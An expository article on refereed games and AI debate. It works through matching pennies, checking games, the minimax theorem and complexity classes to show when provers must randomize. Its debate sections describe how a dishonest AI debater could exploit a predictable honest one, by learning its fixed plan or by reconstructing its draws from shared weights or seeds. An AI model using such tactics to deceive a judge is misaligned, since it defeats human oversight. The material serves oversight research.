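# Why competing provers need mixed strategies in imperfect-information refereed games

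## Refereed games, hidden information and the two kinds of strategy

A refereed game is a contest in which two powerful provers argue opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question before a weaker referee, who then names the winner. Theoretical computer scientists devised the model around 1990 to find out how much a limited computer can learn from two stronger ones when it cannot tell which to trust. AI safety researchers have since proposed a similar model, called debate, as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In some refereed games, the prover with the right answer can always win by following a fixed plan. In others, any fixed plan loses to an opponent who has worked it out, so the prover has to choose some moves at random. Whether the prover needs to randomize depends largely on how much each prover knows about what has already happened in the game.

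### The model

Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit the model to Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz. The referee and both provers receive the same input, a string of symbols that states a yes-or-no question. The first prover argues for yes and the second for no. The provers have unlimited computing power, but the referee must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This also limits the number and length of the messages it can exchange. The referee may also toss coins. One prover's win is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

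The prover whose assigned answer is correct is the honest prover, and the other is the dishonest prover. Kol and Raz assume that the honest prover follows the protocol, while the dishonest one may do anything.

Such a contest is useful only if the prover defending the truth has an advantage. Feigenbaum (1998) states the usual requirement in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*. If the correct answer is yes, the first prover must have a strategy that wins with probability at least 2/3 against any strategy the second prover might use. If the correct answer is no, the same must hold with the provers' roles reversed. An "exact" version sets the threshold at 1/2. The honest prover's strategy must therefore work even against an opponent who knows it.

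The exact figure of 2/3 doesn't matter. As Gutoski notes in the thesis *Short Quantum Games* (2005), the referee can run the game many times in succession and take the majority result, and the chance of a wrong verdict then falls exponentially with the number of repetitions. With 101 repetitions, it is below one in a thousand.

### Open debate and what a referee can hide

In the simplest refereed game, no information is hidden. The provers take turns, each sees every message as it arrives, and the referee reads the whole transcript at the end. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of counting the primes below a huge number. Checking the candidates one at a time would take the referee time exponential in the number of digits. Instead, the first prover states the total and the counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong,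 at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and the second prover points to it. The first prover then splits that half in the same way, and this continues until the dispute is about a single number, which the referee can test. For a number of 100 binary digits, this takes about 100 steps.

Neither prover needs to randomize here. An honest first prover gives true counts throughout, and an honest second prover always has a false count to point at. Provers don't need to randomize in open games in general, as reasoning backwards shows. Whoever sends the last message knows everything that came before it, and so either has a winning message or does not. That settles who wins from every position one move from the end, which settles every position two moves from the end, and so on back to the start, where one of the provers has a fixed plan that wins every time. If the referee tosses coins in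 full view, the same reasoning gives a fixed plan that wins as often as any plan can.

The argument fails when a prover must move without knowing everything that has happened so far, which game theorists call imperfect information. A referee can create this situation by hiding its coin flips, the other prover's messages, or its questions to that prover.

Hidden coins change little if neither prover gets any hint of a toss until the game is over, because the referee could just as well toss the coin afterwards. Feigenbaum surveys debates in which the referee lets the provers finish and then reads a few randomly chosen bits of the transcript. These debates decide exactly the same problems as debates in which the referee reads the whole transcript. The coins begin to matter when the referee acts on them during play, for instance by letting a toss decide what it asks one prover, so that the two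 provers learn different things about the toss.

When one prover's message is hidden, the other must answer a claim it has not seen. Hiding a question keeps the referee's random coins secret. If the referee spot-checks one prover with a randomly chosen question, an opponent who saw the question would know which part of the argument was being checked and could adjust its own answers accordingly. The referee can keep the question secret even if it later passes on the answer, or it can publish the question and withhold the answer.

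Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, separates games of complete information, in which every prover knows all the messages, from games of incomplete information, in which each prover sees only its own exchange with the referee. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, present a model that also covers games in between. In this model, all messages pass through the referee, who relays to each side only what the rules prescribe.

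### Pure, mixed and behaviour strategies

Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which hiding information makes a difference. Each player puts down a coin, heads or tails, without seeing the other's. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. A referee can run the game by privately asking each prover for "heads" or "tails" and comparing the answers. The referee uses no randomness and both provers know the question, so the only thing hidden from each prover is the other's answer.

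A pure strategy is a complete plan that fixes one action for every situation the player can distinguish. The idea is central to von Neumann's *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), which founded the mathematical theory of such games. Kjeldsen explains in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (2001) that because the plan accounts for everything a player might learn during the game, a game of any length reduces to each player choosing one plan without knowing the other's choice.

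One round of matching pennies has two pure strategies, heads and tails. Suppose the players play two rounds and reveal both coins after the first. Each player can then face five situations, which are the start and the four possible outcomes of round one. With two actions in each, a player has 32 pure strategies. The number is far larger in a refereed game of any substantial size. Feigenbaum points out that a single pure strategy has size exponential in the length of the input, and that an arbitrary mixed strategy could have doubly exponential size.

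A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player draws one plan from it before play begins and follows it throughout. In von Neumann's version, the player draws a number from an urn. *Mixed and Behavioral Strategies*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a behaviour strategy as a fresh, independent coin toss at each decision. In two-round matching pennies, a mixed strategy spreads its probability over 32 plans, while a behaviour strategy consists of five numbers, the chance of heads in each of the five situations a player can face. An AI model plays a behaviour strategy if it samples each of its outputs, and a pure strategy if it always picks the most likely output.

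A player with perfect recall, meaning one that remembers everything it has seen and done in the game, can achieve the same results with behaviour strategies as with mixed strategies. Harold Kuhn proved that for every mixed strategy of such a player, there is a behaviour strategy that produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities against any opponent.

### Value, minimax and exploitability

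The table gives the first player's probability of winning one round of matching pennies for each pair of pure strategies.

| | Second player: heads | Second player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| First player: heads | 1 | 0 |
| First player: tails | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the players may use only pure strategies. Whichever coin the first player settles on, some reply beats it, so the best winning probability it can guarantee is 0. The second player is no better off. Whichever coin it settles on, the first player can match it, so the lowest figure to which it can hold the first player is 1. With $w(a,b)$ for the entry in row $a$ and column $b$,

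$$\max_a \min_b w(a,b) = 0, \qquad \min_b \max_a w(a,b) = 1.$$

The two sides differ by 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities. Hidden information causes this gap. If the rules let the second player see the first player's coin before choosing, the second player wins every time by showing the opposite side. Both expressions are then 0, and the first player gains nothing by randomizing.

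Émile Borel had already seen that mixing might close such gaps, Forgó reports in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory* (2004), but he could not prove that it always does and even came to doubt it. Von Neumann proved it for every two-player zero-sum game in which each side has finitely many pure strategies. This is the minimax theorem. In words, once the players may mix, the highest winning probability that the first player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the second player can hold it. As a formula, with $x$ and $y$ for the two players' mixed strategies,

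$$\max_x \min_y W(x,y) = \min_y \max_x W(x,y) = v, \qquad W(x,y) = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} x_a\, y_b\, w(a,b).$$

Here $x_a$ is the probability that the first player draws plan $a$, $y_b$ is the probability that the second draws plan $b$, and $W(x,y)$ is the resulting chance that the first player wins. The number $v$ is the value of the game. A strategy is minimax-optimal if it secures the value whatever the opponent does. In two-player zero-sum games, the minimax-optimal strategies are also the equilibrium strategies, so when both players use them, neither can gain by switching alone.

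In matching pennies, suppose the first player shows heads with probability $p$. It wins with probability $p$ against an opponent who always shows heads and $1-p$ against one who always shows tails. An opponent who mixes these two replies cannot push the first player's probability of winning below the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, so the first player can guarantee that much. The guarantee is largest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals 1/2. The same calculation for the second player also gives 1/2, so the value of the game is 1/2. The opponent gains nothing from knowing that $p$ is 1/2, as long as the first player's actual choice of heads or tails stays secret.

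A strategy's exploitability is how far its result against a best-responding opponent falls short of the game's value, which for the first player is $v - \min_y W(x,y)$. A first player who shows heads 60% of the time wins only 40% of rounds against an opponent who always shows tails, so the exploitability is $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$. For either pure strategy it is 0.5. According to Kjeldsen, von Neumann observed that against any strategy outside the optimal set, the opponent has a reply that moves the result past the value in the opponent's favor. Exploitability is therefore zero for minimax-optimal strategies and positive for all others. Results against a single opponent may not reveal a strategy's exploitability. Every strategy, including always showing heads, wins exactly half the time against an opponent who flips a fair coin.

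Minimax-optimal play is cautious. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin wins only half the time even against somebody who always shows heads, while a player who noticed the habit could win every round. Kjeldsen mentions the complaint that the solution concept is too defensive. The complaint has less force in a refereed game, because the 2/3 rule concerns what the honest prover can guarantee against every opponent. It requires the game's value $v$ to be at least 2/3 when the correct answer is yes and at most 1/3 when it is no. Matching pennies by itself has value 1/2 whatever the question, so a referee could not use it to determine the answer. Feigenbaum calls it essential to the model that both provers use mixed strategies.

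### How much open and hidden games can decide

Complexity theory can be used to measure what a referee gains by hiding information. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input length, however long the computation takes. One such problem is working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

EXP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in some polynomial of the input length. It contains PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can pass through only exponentially many states before it repeats one.

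Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in 1981 that open games with polynomially many moves decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Games with hidden messages and polynomially many rounds decide exactly the problems in EXP, and Gutoski's thesis sets out the two halves of this result. Koller and Megiddo found an algorithm in 1992 that solves such games in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, the diagram of every possible course of play. The tree of a refereed game has at most exponential size, so these games decide only problems in EXP. Feige and Kilian proved the converse by constructing a refereed game for every problem in EXP.

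The number of rounds matters as well as the secrecy. Feige and Kilian also proved that if the referee sends each prover one private question, collects the two answers and stops, the game again decides only PSPACE. The results on hidden messages all assume that the provers have perfect recall and can randomize.

### AI debate

AI debate made randomizing a practical question. Irving and colleagues proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The systems train by self-play, improving by playing against copies of themselves. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count debate among the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer check directly. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), each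 judge and question define a two-player zero-sum game whose payoff is the probability of winning. A sound protocol gives the honest prover the larger expected payoff, which is an argument for training by self-play. But training may not find a good strategy even if one exists, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticizes the literature for ignoring how a model learns the correct answer. Irving and colleagues chose to speak of Nash equilibria partly because some of their variants have simultaneous turns, and partly because a model's limited capacity can make a game of perfect information act like one of imperfect information. Even when everyone can read the transcript, a debater that cannot take in all of it is in much the same position as one that never saw all of it.

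## Proofs of when a prover must randomize

Matching pennies contains no claim for a referee to judge. A small checking game adds one and is still simple enough to solve completely.

### The three-line game

One prover must privately send the referee a three-line argument for its answer. If the answer is wrong, at least one line must be false. The other prover, who has not seen the lines, picks two for the referee to check. The referee rules against the first prover if either of those lines is false, and in its favor otherwise.

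An honest author always wins, because all its lines are true. A dishonest author must choose which line to make false, and it gains nothing by making more than one false. The table gives the honest prover's probability of winning against a dishonest author.

| Honest prover names | Line 1 is false | Line 2 is false | Line 3 is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lines 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
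| Lines 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every row contains a 0, so no pure strategy guarantees the honest prover a payoff above 0. If the prover always names lines 1 and 2, an author who puts the falsehood in line 3 wins every time.

Suppose instead that the honest prover draws one of the three pairs at random, each with probability 1/3. Every line belongs to two of the three pairs, so the referee checks the false line with probability 2/3, wherever it is.

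The honest prover cannot do better than 2/3. If the author puts the falsehood in each line with probability 1/3, any pair the honest prover names contains it with probability 2/3, and mixing over pairs does not change that. Since the honest prover can also secure 2/3, the value of the game is 2/3.

The same bound follows from linear programming, the theory of maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints, which von Stengel (1999), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, applies to zero-sum games in general. Write $p_i$ for the probability that the honest prover leaves line $i$ unchecked. The prover wants the largest guarantee $u$ that satisfies

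$$1-p_1 \ge u, \qquad 1-p_2 \ge u, \qquad 1-p_3 \ge u, \qquad p_1+p_2+p_3=1.$$

Adding the three inequalities gives $2 \ge 3u$, so $u$ cannot exceed 2/3. The equal weights on the inequalities are the author's optimal mixed strategy. By the duality theorem of linear programming, every finite zero-sum game has weights that give a bound equal to the best guarantee, and the minimax theorem follows.

The uniform draw is also the honest prover's only optimal strategy. The honest prover's guarantee is 1 minus the largest of the three $p_i$, which reaches 2/3 only when all three are equal. A prover that leaves out line 3 half the time and each of the other lines a quarter of the time guarantees only 1/2, so its exploitability is 1/6. When the honest prover names $k$ of $n$ lines, the same reasoning gives a value of $k/n$.

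Equal probabilities are optimal here because the three lines are interchangeable. The textbook *Game Theory, Alive* illustrates the uses and limits of such symmetry with a game in which a submarine occupies two adjacent squares of a three-by-three grid and a bomber picks one square. Rotating the board by 90 degrees turns any optimal strategy into another optimal one, and the average of the four rotated versions is also optimal. The bomber can therefore give the four corners equal probabilities, and likewise the four squares in the middle of a side, but a corner and a mid-side square need not have the same probability. An optimal bomber picks each mid-side square with probability 1/4 and never picks a corner or the center.

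The value of the three-line game depends heavily on who sees what.

| What a prover sees before choosing | Honest prover's winning probability under best play |
|---|---|
| The dishonest author sees which lines the honest prover will name | 0 |
| Neither sees the other's choice | 2/3 |
| The honest prover sees the lines | 1 |

If the honest prover sees the lines, it can win every time with a pure strategy by naming the false line and any other. If the lines are hidden, it can still win two thirds of the time by randomizing, but a pure strategy no longer guarantees it any chance of winning.

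### Two lines and an uneven mix

Real arguments usually have some parts that are easier to check than others. Suppose a dishonest author writes two lines, A and B, one of them false, and the honest prover names one for the referee to check. The check always catches a false A but catches a false B only half the time, perhaps because B is a long calculation and the referee has time to redo only half of it.

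| Honest prover names | Line A is false | Line B is false |
|---|---|---|
| Line A | 1 | 0 |
| Line B | 0 | 1/2 |

Let $q$ be the probability that the honest prover names A. It wins with probability $q$ if the falsehood is in A and $(1-q)/2$ if it is in B. Raising $q$ improves the first figure and worsens the second, so the guarantee is largest where they are equal:

$$q = \frac{1-q}{2}, \qquad \text{so } q = \frac13.$$

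The guarantee is then 1/3. An even split guarantees only 1/4, because it wins half the time against a falsehood in A but only a quarter of the time against one in B. The author's best mix puts the falsehood in A with probability 1/3 and in B with probability 2/3. Against this mix, naming A wins with probability 1/3, and naming B wins with probability $2/3 \times 1/2$, which is also 1/3, so the value is 1/3.

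The honest prover should name the line with the better check less often. The author cares about the chance that the referee catches the falsehood, which is the probability that the line is checked multiplied by the probability that the check works. A check that always works can therefore deter the author even if the prover rarely asks for it. If the prover names A, the line with the better check, two-thirds of the time, the author moves the falsehood to B, where the referee catches it one time in six.

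The rule extends to any number of lines. If a check of line $i$ exposes a falsehood there with probability $d_i > 0$, and the honest prover may name one line, it should name each line with probability proportional to $1/d_i$. The value is then

$$v = \frac{1}{1/d_1 + 1/d_2 + \cdots + 1/d_n}.$$

With $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = 1/2$, this gives 1/3 again. The author should place the falsehood with the same probabilities. A similar rule appears in games where a searcher checks boxes one at a time, repeatedly if necessary, to find someone hiding in one of them. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) describes hiding in each box with probability proportional to its search time divided by its detection probability as "a reasonable choice". This strategy is optimal when all the boxes are identical.

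*Game Theory, Alive* opens its chapter on zero-sum games with another form of the two-line game. One player hides either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right, and the other picks a hand and keeps what it holds. The payoffs and the value, 2/3 of a coin, are twice those of the checking game. The chooser should pick the hand that may hold two coins only a third of the time.

A refereed game requires a winning probability of 2/3, and the referee can raise the probability from 1/3 to that level by repetition. It asks for several fresh arguments in turn and rules against the author if any check exposes a falsehood. An honest author still always wins. A dishonest one escapes each round with probability at most 2/3, so three rounds catch it with probability at least $1-(2/3)^3$, or about 70%. An honest prover that splits its checks evenly needs four rounds to exceed 2/3. One that always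 names the same line never reaches 2/3, because the author can put every falsehood in the other line.

As in matching pennies, randomizing makes no difference against an opponent who plays optimally. The honest prover then wins a third of the time whether it always names A, always names B or mixes the two in any proportion. Von Stengel credits John Nash with the general condition that a mixed strategy is a best reply exactly when every pure strategy it uses is itself a best reply. A prover that played only against an optimal author would therefore have no reason to prefer the right mix to any other. The honest prover mixes because otherwise the author could move the falsehood and do better.

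A prover does not always need to randomize when moves are hidden. Suppose the referee also offers a light check of both lines that exposes a falsehood in either one with probability 40%. The honest prover can ask for the light check every time and guarantee 40%, which is the new value of the game. The author still has to mix. If it always put the falsehood in A, naming A would catch it every time, and if it always put it in B, naming B would catch it half the time. In general, a prover needs to randomize when none of its pure strategies secures the value, which can be true of one prover and not the other.

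### When a fixed plan is enough

A short proof makes precise the earlier argument that provers in open games never need to randomize. Assign every position $s$ in the game a number $V(s)$, working backwards from the end. At a final position, $V(s)$ is 1 if the first prover has won and 0 if it has lost. At earlier positions,

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} \text{the largest } V \text{ among the next positions} & \text{if the first prover moves,}\\ \text{the smallest } V \text{ among the next positions} & \text{if the second prover moves,}\\ \text{the average } V \text{ of the next positions} & \text{if the referee tosses a public coin,}\end{cases}$$

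with the average weighted by the probabilities of the toss.

Let the first prover always move to a next position with the largest $V$. From any position $s$, it then wins with probability at least $V(s)$, whatever the second prover does. This is true at the end of the game. Suppose it is true of every position with fewer moves left than $s$. If the first prover moves at $s$, it picks a position whose $V$ equals $V(s)$. If the second prover moves, every position it can pick has a $V$ of at least $V(s)$. If the referee tosses a coin, the average $V$ of the next positions is exactly $V(s)$. The claim therefore holds at $s$ too, and by induction at every position. The same argument shows that the second prover can keep the first prover's probability of winning to at most $V(s)$ by always picking a position with the smallest $V$. So the value of the game is $V$ at the start, and both provers can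 secure it with pure strategies.

Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, trace this result for games like chess to Zermelo's 1913 work. They point out that a player can announce such a plan without doing any worse. The proof still holds when random moves are public, so it also covers backgammon and what Feigenbaum calls a game against nature, in which such moves replace one of the two provers.

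The proof fails when a prover cannot tell which position it is in. In game theory, an information set is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart, and the player has to act the same way at all of them. In the three-line game, the honest prover has a single information set containing three positions, one for each place the falsehood could be. The prover could win from each position if it knew which one it was in, but no single pair of lines wins from all three.

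The dishonest author also has to mix, although it moves first and has missed nothing, because the honest prover will not see its move. How well it works to put the falsehood in line 3 depends on which lines the honest prover names, and the honest prover cannot base that choice on where the falsehood is. The positions after the author's move therefore have no $V$ of their own, and the backward calculation cannot start. The proof works only if both provers see everything.

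There is one kind of hidden information that the proof can absorb, which is ignorance that both provers share. Suppose the referee tosses a coin $c$ in secret, and neither prover receives any hint of the result until it has made its last move. For any two plans $a$ and $b$, the first prover's chance of winning is then an ordinary average,

$$w(a,b) = \sum_c \Pr(c)\, w(a,b,c).$$

If everything else in the game is open, each final position has such an average, and the backward calculation can start from those averages instead of 1s and 0s. Both provers again have optimal pure strategies, so a judge's secret spot check at the end of a debate does not by itself force either side to randomize.

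In the three-line game, the referee could pick the two lines at random itself instead of asking the honest prover to name them. It would still catch a false line two-thirds of the time, and neither prover would need to randomize. In the debates with spot checks that Feigenbaum surveys, the referee also chooses at random what to check, but it reads only a constant number of bits from the transcript, however long the debate is. The number of coins it tosses grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

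The averaging argument no longer applies once one prover learns something about the coin during play. *Game Theory, Alive* gives an example in which the first player chooses up or down, the second sees this choice and then chooses left or right, and a coin toss determines what the second player pays the first.

| First player | Heads, left | Heads, right | Tails, left | Tails, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
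| Up | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Down | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

If neither player knows the toss, the first can collect 5 on average by always choosing down, whatever the second does. Now suppose only the first player sees the coin. Up yields more after heads and down yields more after tails, whichever way the second player goes. But if the first player chooses accordingly, the second can infer the toss and answer up with right and down with left. The first player then collects 2 or 4, which is 3 on average, and would do better to ignore the coin and always choose down.

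A pure strategy is still optimal in this example, but a player with private information often has to randomize to use that information without revealing it. Koller and Pfeffer cite a simplified poker game that Kuhn analyzed in 1950. The game has three cards and one round of betting, each player sees only their own card, and optimal play involves randomizing.

Nor does a prover need to randomize if it can win with certainty. Suppose a mixed strategy $x$ wins with probability 1 against every opposing plan. For any opposing plan $b$,

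$$\sum_a x_a\, w(a,b) = 1.$$

The probabilities $x_a$ add up to 1, and no $w(a,b)$ is greater than 1, so the sum $\sum_a x_a w(a,b)$ can reach 1 only if $w(a,b) = 1$ for every plan $a$ that the prover might draw. This holds for every $b$, so each of those plans wins with certainty against all opponents. In the debates with spot checks, the referee always rules for the first prover when the correct answer is yes, if that prover plays well, so an honest first prover can use a fixed plan.

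This reasoning does not extend to provers that win almost always. Suppose an argument has 1,000 lines, one of them false, and the honest prover can name 999. If it omits a line at random, it wins 99.9% of the time. A fixed choice guarantees nothing, because the author can put the falsehood in the omitted line.

If a mixed strategy wins with high enough probability, some single plan in the mix always wins, and the probability needed depends on how many plans the opponent has. Suppose the opponent has $N$ plans, the referee tosses no coins, and the mixed strategy loses to each plan with probability less than $1/N$. The chance that a randomly drawn plan loses to at least one of the $N$ is then less than 1, so some plan in the mix beats them all. The 1,000-line game just misses this condition, because the author has 1,000 plans and the mixed strategy loses to each with probability exactly 1/1,000.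 In a refereed game with many rounds, the number of plans can be doubly exponential in the input length, so the condition can require a doubly exponentially small chance of losing.

### What the opponent has to know

All these proofs judge a strategy by how it does against the opponent's best reply. One might object that an opponent can exploit a fixed plan only if it knows the plan. In the three-line game, an honest prover that always names lines 1 and 2 wins two-thirds of the time, as often as it would by randomizing, if the author doesn't know the plan and places the falsehood at random.

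The objection is correct about that author, but relying on it is risky. Suppose the author has found out the plan with probability $k$ and otherwise places the falsehood at random. The fixed plan then wins with probability $\tfrac23(1-k)$, which is 60% when $k$ is 10%, while the random draw still wins with probability $\tfrac23$. The fixed plan therefore never does better than the random draw against such an author. To gain from a fixed plan, the honest prover would have to know something about the author's habits, such as a reluctance to use line 3.

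*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* builds a general theory on this idea. In its model, each player has a private estimate of the probability that the opponent has found out its mixed strategy. For almost all two-player games, the model can closely reproduce the usual equilibria, even though almost every player has a strictly best choice. The paper concludes that an equilibrium mix is partly deliberate randomizing and partly the opponent's uncertainty about how the player will randomize. Some deliberate randomizing always remains when the best replies form a cycle, as they do in the two-line game. If the prover names A, the author should put the falsehood in B. The prover should then name B, so the author should switch to A, and the cycle starts again.

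The objection fails for refereed games because the 2/3 rule covers every strategy the dishonest prover might use. One such strategy is to put the falsehood in line 3, which beats the fixed plan whether the prover chose that line from knowledge, habit or luck.

As in matching pennies, a prover that plays a minimax-optimal mix can publish its probabilities, as long as the draw stays secret until the opponent has moved. Holzman (2025) writes in *The Minimax Property in Infinite Two-Person Win-Lose Games* that the opponent may know the mixed strategy "but not its realization". After the draw, the prover holds a pure strategy, which is as easy to exploit as any other pure strategy if it leaks.

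Publishing the probabilities is safe only because each player has finitely many pure strategies. In Holzman's standard counterexample, each player names a positive whole number and the larger number wins. If one player announces a mixed strategy, the other can find a number large enough to win with probability arbitrarily close to 1, so no mixed strategy guarantees any fixed positive probability of winning. Refereed games avoid this problem because the referee's time limit bounds the length of every message.

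Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued that a rational player should prepare for such a well-informed opponent. According to Hart and colleagues (1994), Ellsberg in 1956 and Aumann and Maschler in 1972 criticized that argument as incomplete. Aumann and Maschler's *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* gave examples meant to cast doubt on the view that players with perfect recall should follow minimax-optimal behaviour strategies.

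*Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, states an assumption that would complete the argument. The player believes that, whatever strategy it adopts, the opponent will have accurate beliefs about that strategy and respond optimally. The player then cannot expect more than the game's value from any strategy, and a minimax-optimal strategy guarantees that value, so no other strategy is better. A player who doubts that the opponent is so well informed may reasonably choose differently.

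Computer players have more reason than most to make this assumption. Koller and Pfeffer warn that an opponent can sometimes read a program's code, and that "intensive testing" reveals the strategy of a program that always plays the same way. In the three-line game, one test is enough if the author sees which lines the referee checked.

Training can produce an opponent that exploits a prover's plan even if no one has studied that plan. Suppose a learning author plays many rounds against a prover that always names lines 1 and 2. The author tries putting the falsehood in each of the three lines, wins only when it is in line 3, and so uses line 3 more and more. It can learn this best reply without a model of what the other prover is doing, because training rewards whatever works.

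Shared weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, can also give a dishonest prover information about the honest one. In self-play, both debaters are copies of the same model. If the model always picks its most likely output, a dishonest copy that can reconstruct the honest prover's input could, in principle, run the same calculation and find out which lines the honest prover will name. If the honest copy samples its output instead, the dishonest copy can calculate the probabilities but not the draw, and the minimax guarantee requires only that the draw stay hidden. The two copies must then use separate sources of randomness, because software usually generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and a copy that has the other's seed can reproduce every draw.

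## Complexity results for provers limited to pure strategies

Complexity theorists studied games with hidden information before they let the players randomize. Gary Peterson and John Reif introduced a multiplayer version in 1979, and *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information* gives algorithms for it. Reif also analyzed the two-player case. *On Reif's algorithm for games of incomplete information* (2015) describes his model as one in which part of a position can be private to one player, and the other player's moves cannot depend on that part. The question is whether a player has a pure strategy that always wins.

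In their 1995 model of refereed games, Feigenbaum and colleagues let both provers use mixed strategies instead of pure ones. Feigenbaum later called the earlier attempts to match complexity classes with pure-strategy games "unsatisfactory" and cited the 1995 paper for the reasons. At least two problems with pure strategies are easy to demonstrate.

### What goes wrong without mixing

In some games, neither player has a winning plan. Matching pennies can be written as a logical formula, in a notation that Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, credit to Peterson and colleagues:

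$$\forall x\;\, \exists y(\,)\;\, (x = y).$$

The empty brackets mean that the player who picks $y$ does not see $x$. The formula is false because no single $y$ equals both heads and tails, but the player who picks $x$ has no winning plan either. If a model's outcome depends only on whether one player has a winning plan, this game counts as a loss for that player, even though the other player cannot force a win.

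A referee cannot use such a one-sided test. In the three-line game, the test separates right answers from wrong ones because an honest author has a plan that always wins and a dishonest author has none. But the referee is too weak to determine whether a winning plan exists, so it must judge by who wins when the provers play. If the author is dishonest and neither side may mix strategies, the honest prover has no plan that guarantees it any chance of winning, and the referee could reach the wrong verdict every time.

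Pure strategies also remove part of the effect of hiding messages. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen prove in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance* that, in games with perfect recall and no chance moves, a pure strategy guarantees exactly as much against an opponent who sees everything as against one who does not. Without chance moves, a fixed pure strategy and an all-seeing opponent's best reply to it produce a single course of play. An opponent who sees less can plan the same moves in advance. This could fail only if the opponent had to act differently at two positions it cannot tell apart, and with perfect recall no course of play passes through two such positions.

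So if the referee tosses no coins and the first prover may not randomize, hiding the first prover's messages from the second does not help the first. In the three-line game, for example, keeping the honest prover's choice of lines secret raises its guarantee from 0 to 2/3 if it randomizes, but leaves the guarantee at 0 if it does not.

Chance moves by the referee can supply the randomness that a prover limited to pure strategies lacks. Suppose the referee in matching pennies first sends the first prover a private random bit. The plan "heads on 0, tails on 1" is a pure strategy, and it wins half the time against any opponent who sees neither the bit nor the first prover's coin.

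### The exact and approximate rules

The exact and approximate rules in the 1995 model are easiest to compare in terms of the game's value $v$.

| | Correct answer is yes | Correct answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | $v \ge 1/2$ | $v < 1/2$ |
| Approximate rule | $v \ge 2/3$ | $v \le 1/3$ |

With mixed strategies, the minimax theorem gives every game a value, which is either below 1/2 or not, so each referee's procedure decides some problem under the exact rule. This can fail with pure strategies, because in every game either the first prover would need a plan that guarantees at least 1/2 or the second would need a plan that holds the first below 1/2. Neither prover has such a plan in matching pennies, where the first can guarantee only 0 and the second cannot hold the first below 1.

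The exact rule makes a game easier to design, but the referee may need very many repetitions to apply it. If the value can be as close to 1/2 as $1/2 - 2^{-n}$, the referee needs on the order of $4^n$ repetitions to distinguish it from 1/2, which is about a trillion for $n = 20$. Under the approximate rule, a modest number of repetitions makes errors rare, but the designer must ensure that no input produces a value between 1/3 and 2/3.

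### Classification by information and recall

Feigenbaum and colleagues asked which problems a referee can decide, depending on what the provers see and remember. The table combines their results with earlier ones on open games and later ones by Feige and Kilian. NEXP, which contains EXP, is the class of problems whose yes-answers have proofs, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. coNEXP is the class of problems whose no-answers have such proofs.

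| What the provers see and remember | Exact rule | Approximate rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both see everything | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Both have perfect recall, but not everything is open | EXP | EXP with polynomially many rounds, PSPACE with one |
| Only the first prover forgets | NEXP | NEXP |
| Only the second prover forgets | coNEXP | coNEXP |

An example from Li and colleagues shows why a referee can decide more problems when a prover forgets. The first prover claims that a graph, a set of points with lines joining some of them, can be colored with three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. The second prover picks two points, possibly the same point twice, and the referee asks the first prover for the color of each. The first prover loses if it gives one point two colors, or gives two joined points the same color.

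A prover that remembers the first question can always fit its second answer to it, and so wins on any graph. If the prover has forgotten the first question, it wins every time only if all its answers come from one valid coloring, because the referee is in effect questioning two witnesses separately. When both provers forget, the known lower and upper bounds are close but do not match. Gutoski reports that such games can decide every problem an exponential-time computer could decide if it got instant answers to questions in NP, and no problem outside the second level of the exponential hierarchy, a series of classes built on NEXP.

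With perfect recall and some information hidden, the exact rule gives EXP, but the 1995 paper left open whether the approximate rule does too. Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that it does with polynomially many rounds, but that it gives only PSPACE with one round. In 2010, Gutoski still listed as open the case where the number of messages is fixed but greater than one question and one answer.

The exact rule can make even simpler games much harder to solve. Suppose the referee asks nothing, each prover sends one message without seeing the other's, and the referee computes the winner from the two messages. Finding the exact value of such a game is as hard as any problem in EXP, according to *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games*. Estimating the value to within a fixed margin is much easier, since a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can do it if given instant answers to NP questions.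 The exact problem is hard because it requires distinguishing values that differ very slightly.

### The cost of finding a strategy

All these classes describe provers with unlimited computing power, so they don't measure how much work it takes to find a good strategy. Li and colleagues note that pure strategies are easier to predict, interpret and verify than mixed ones, which matters in safety-critical systems.

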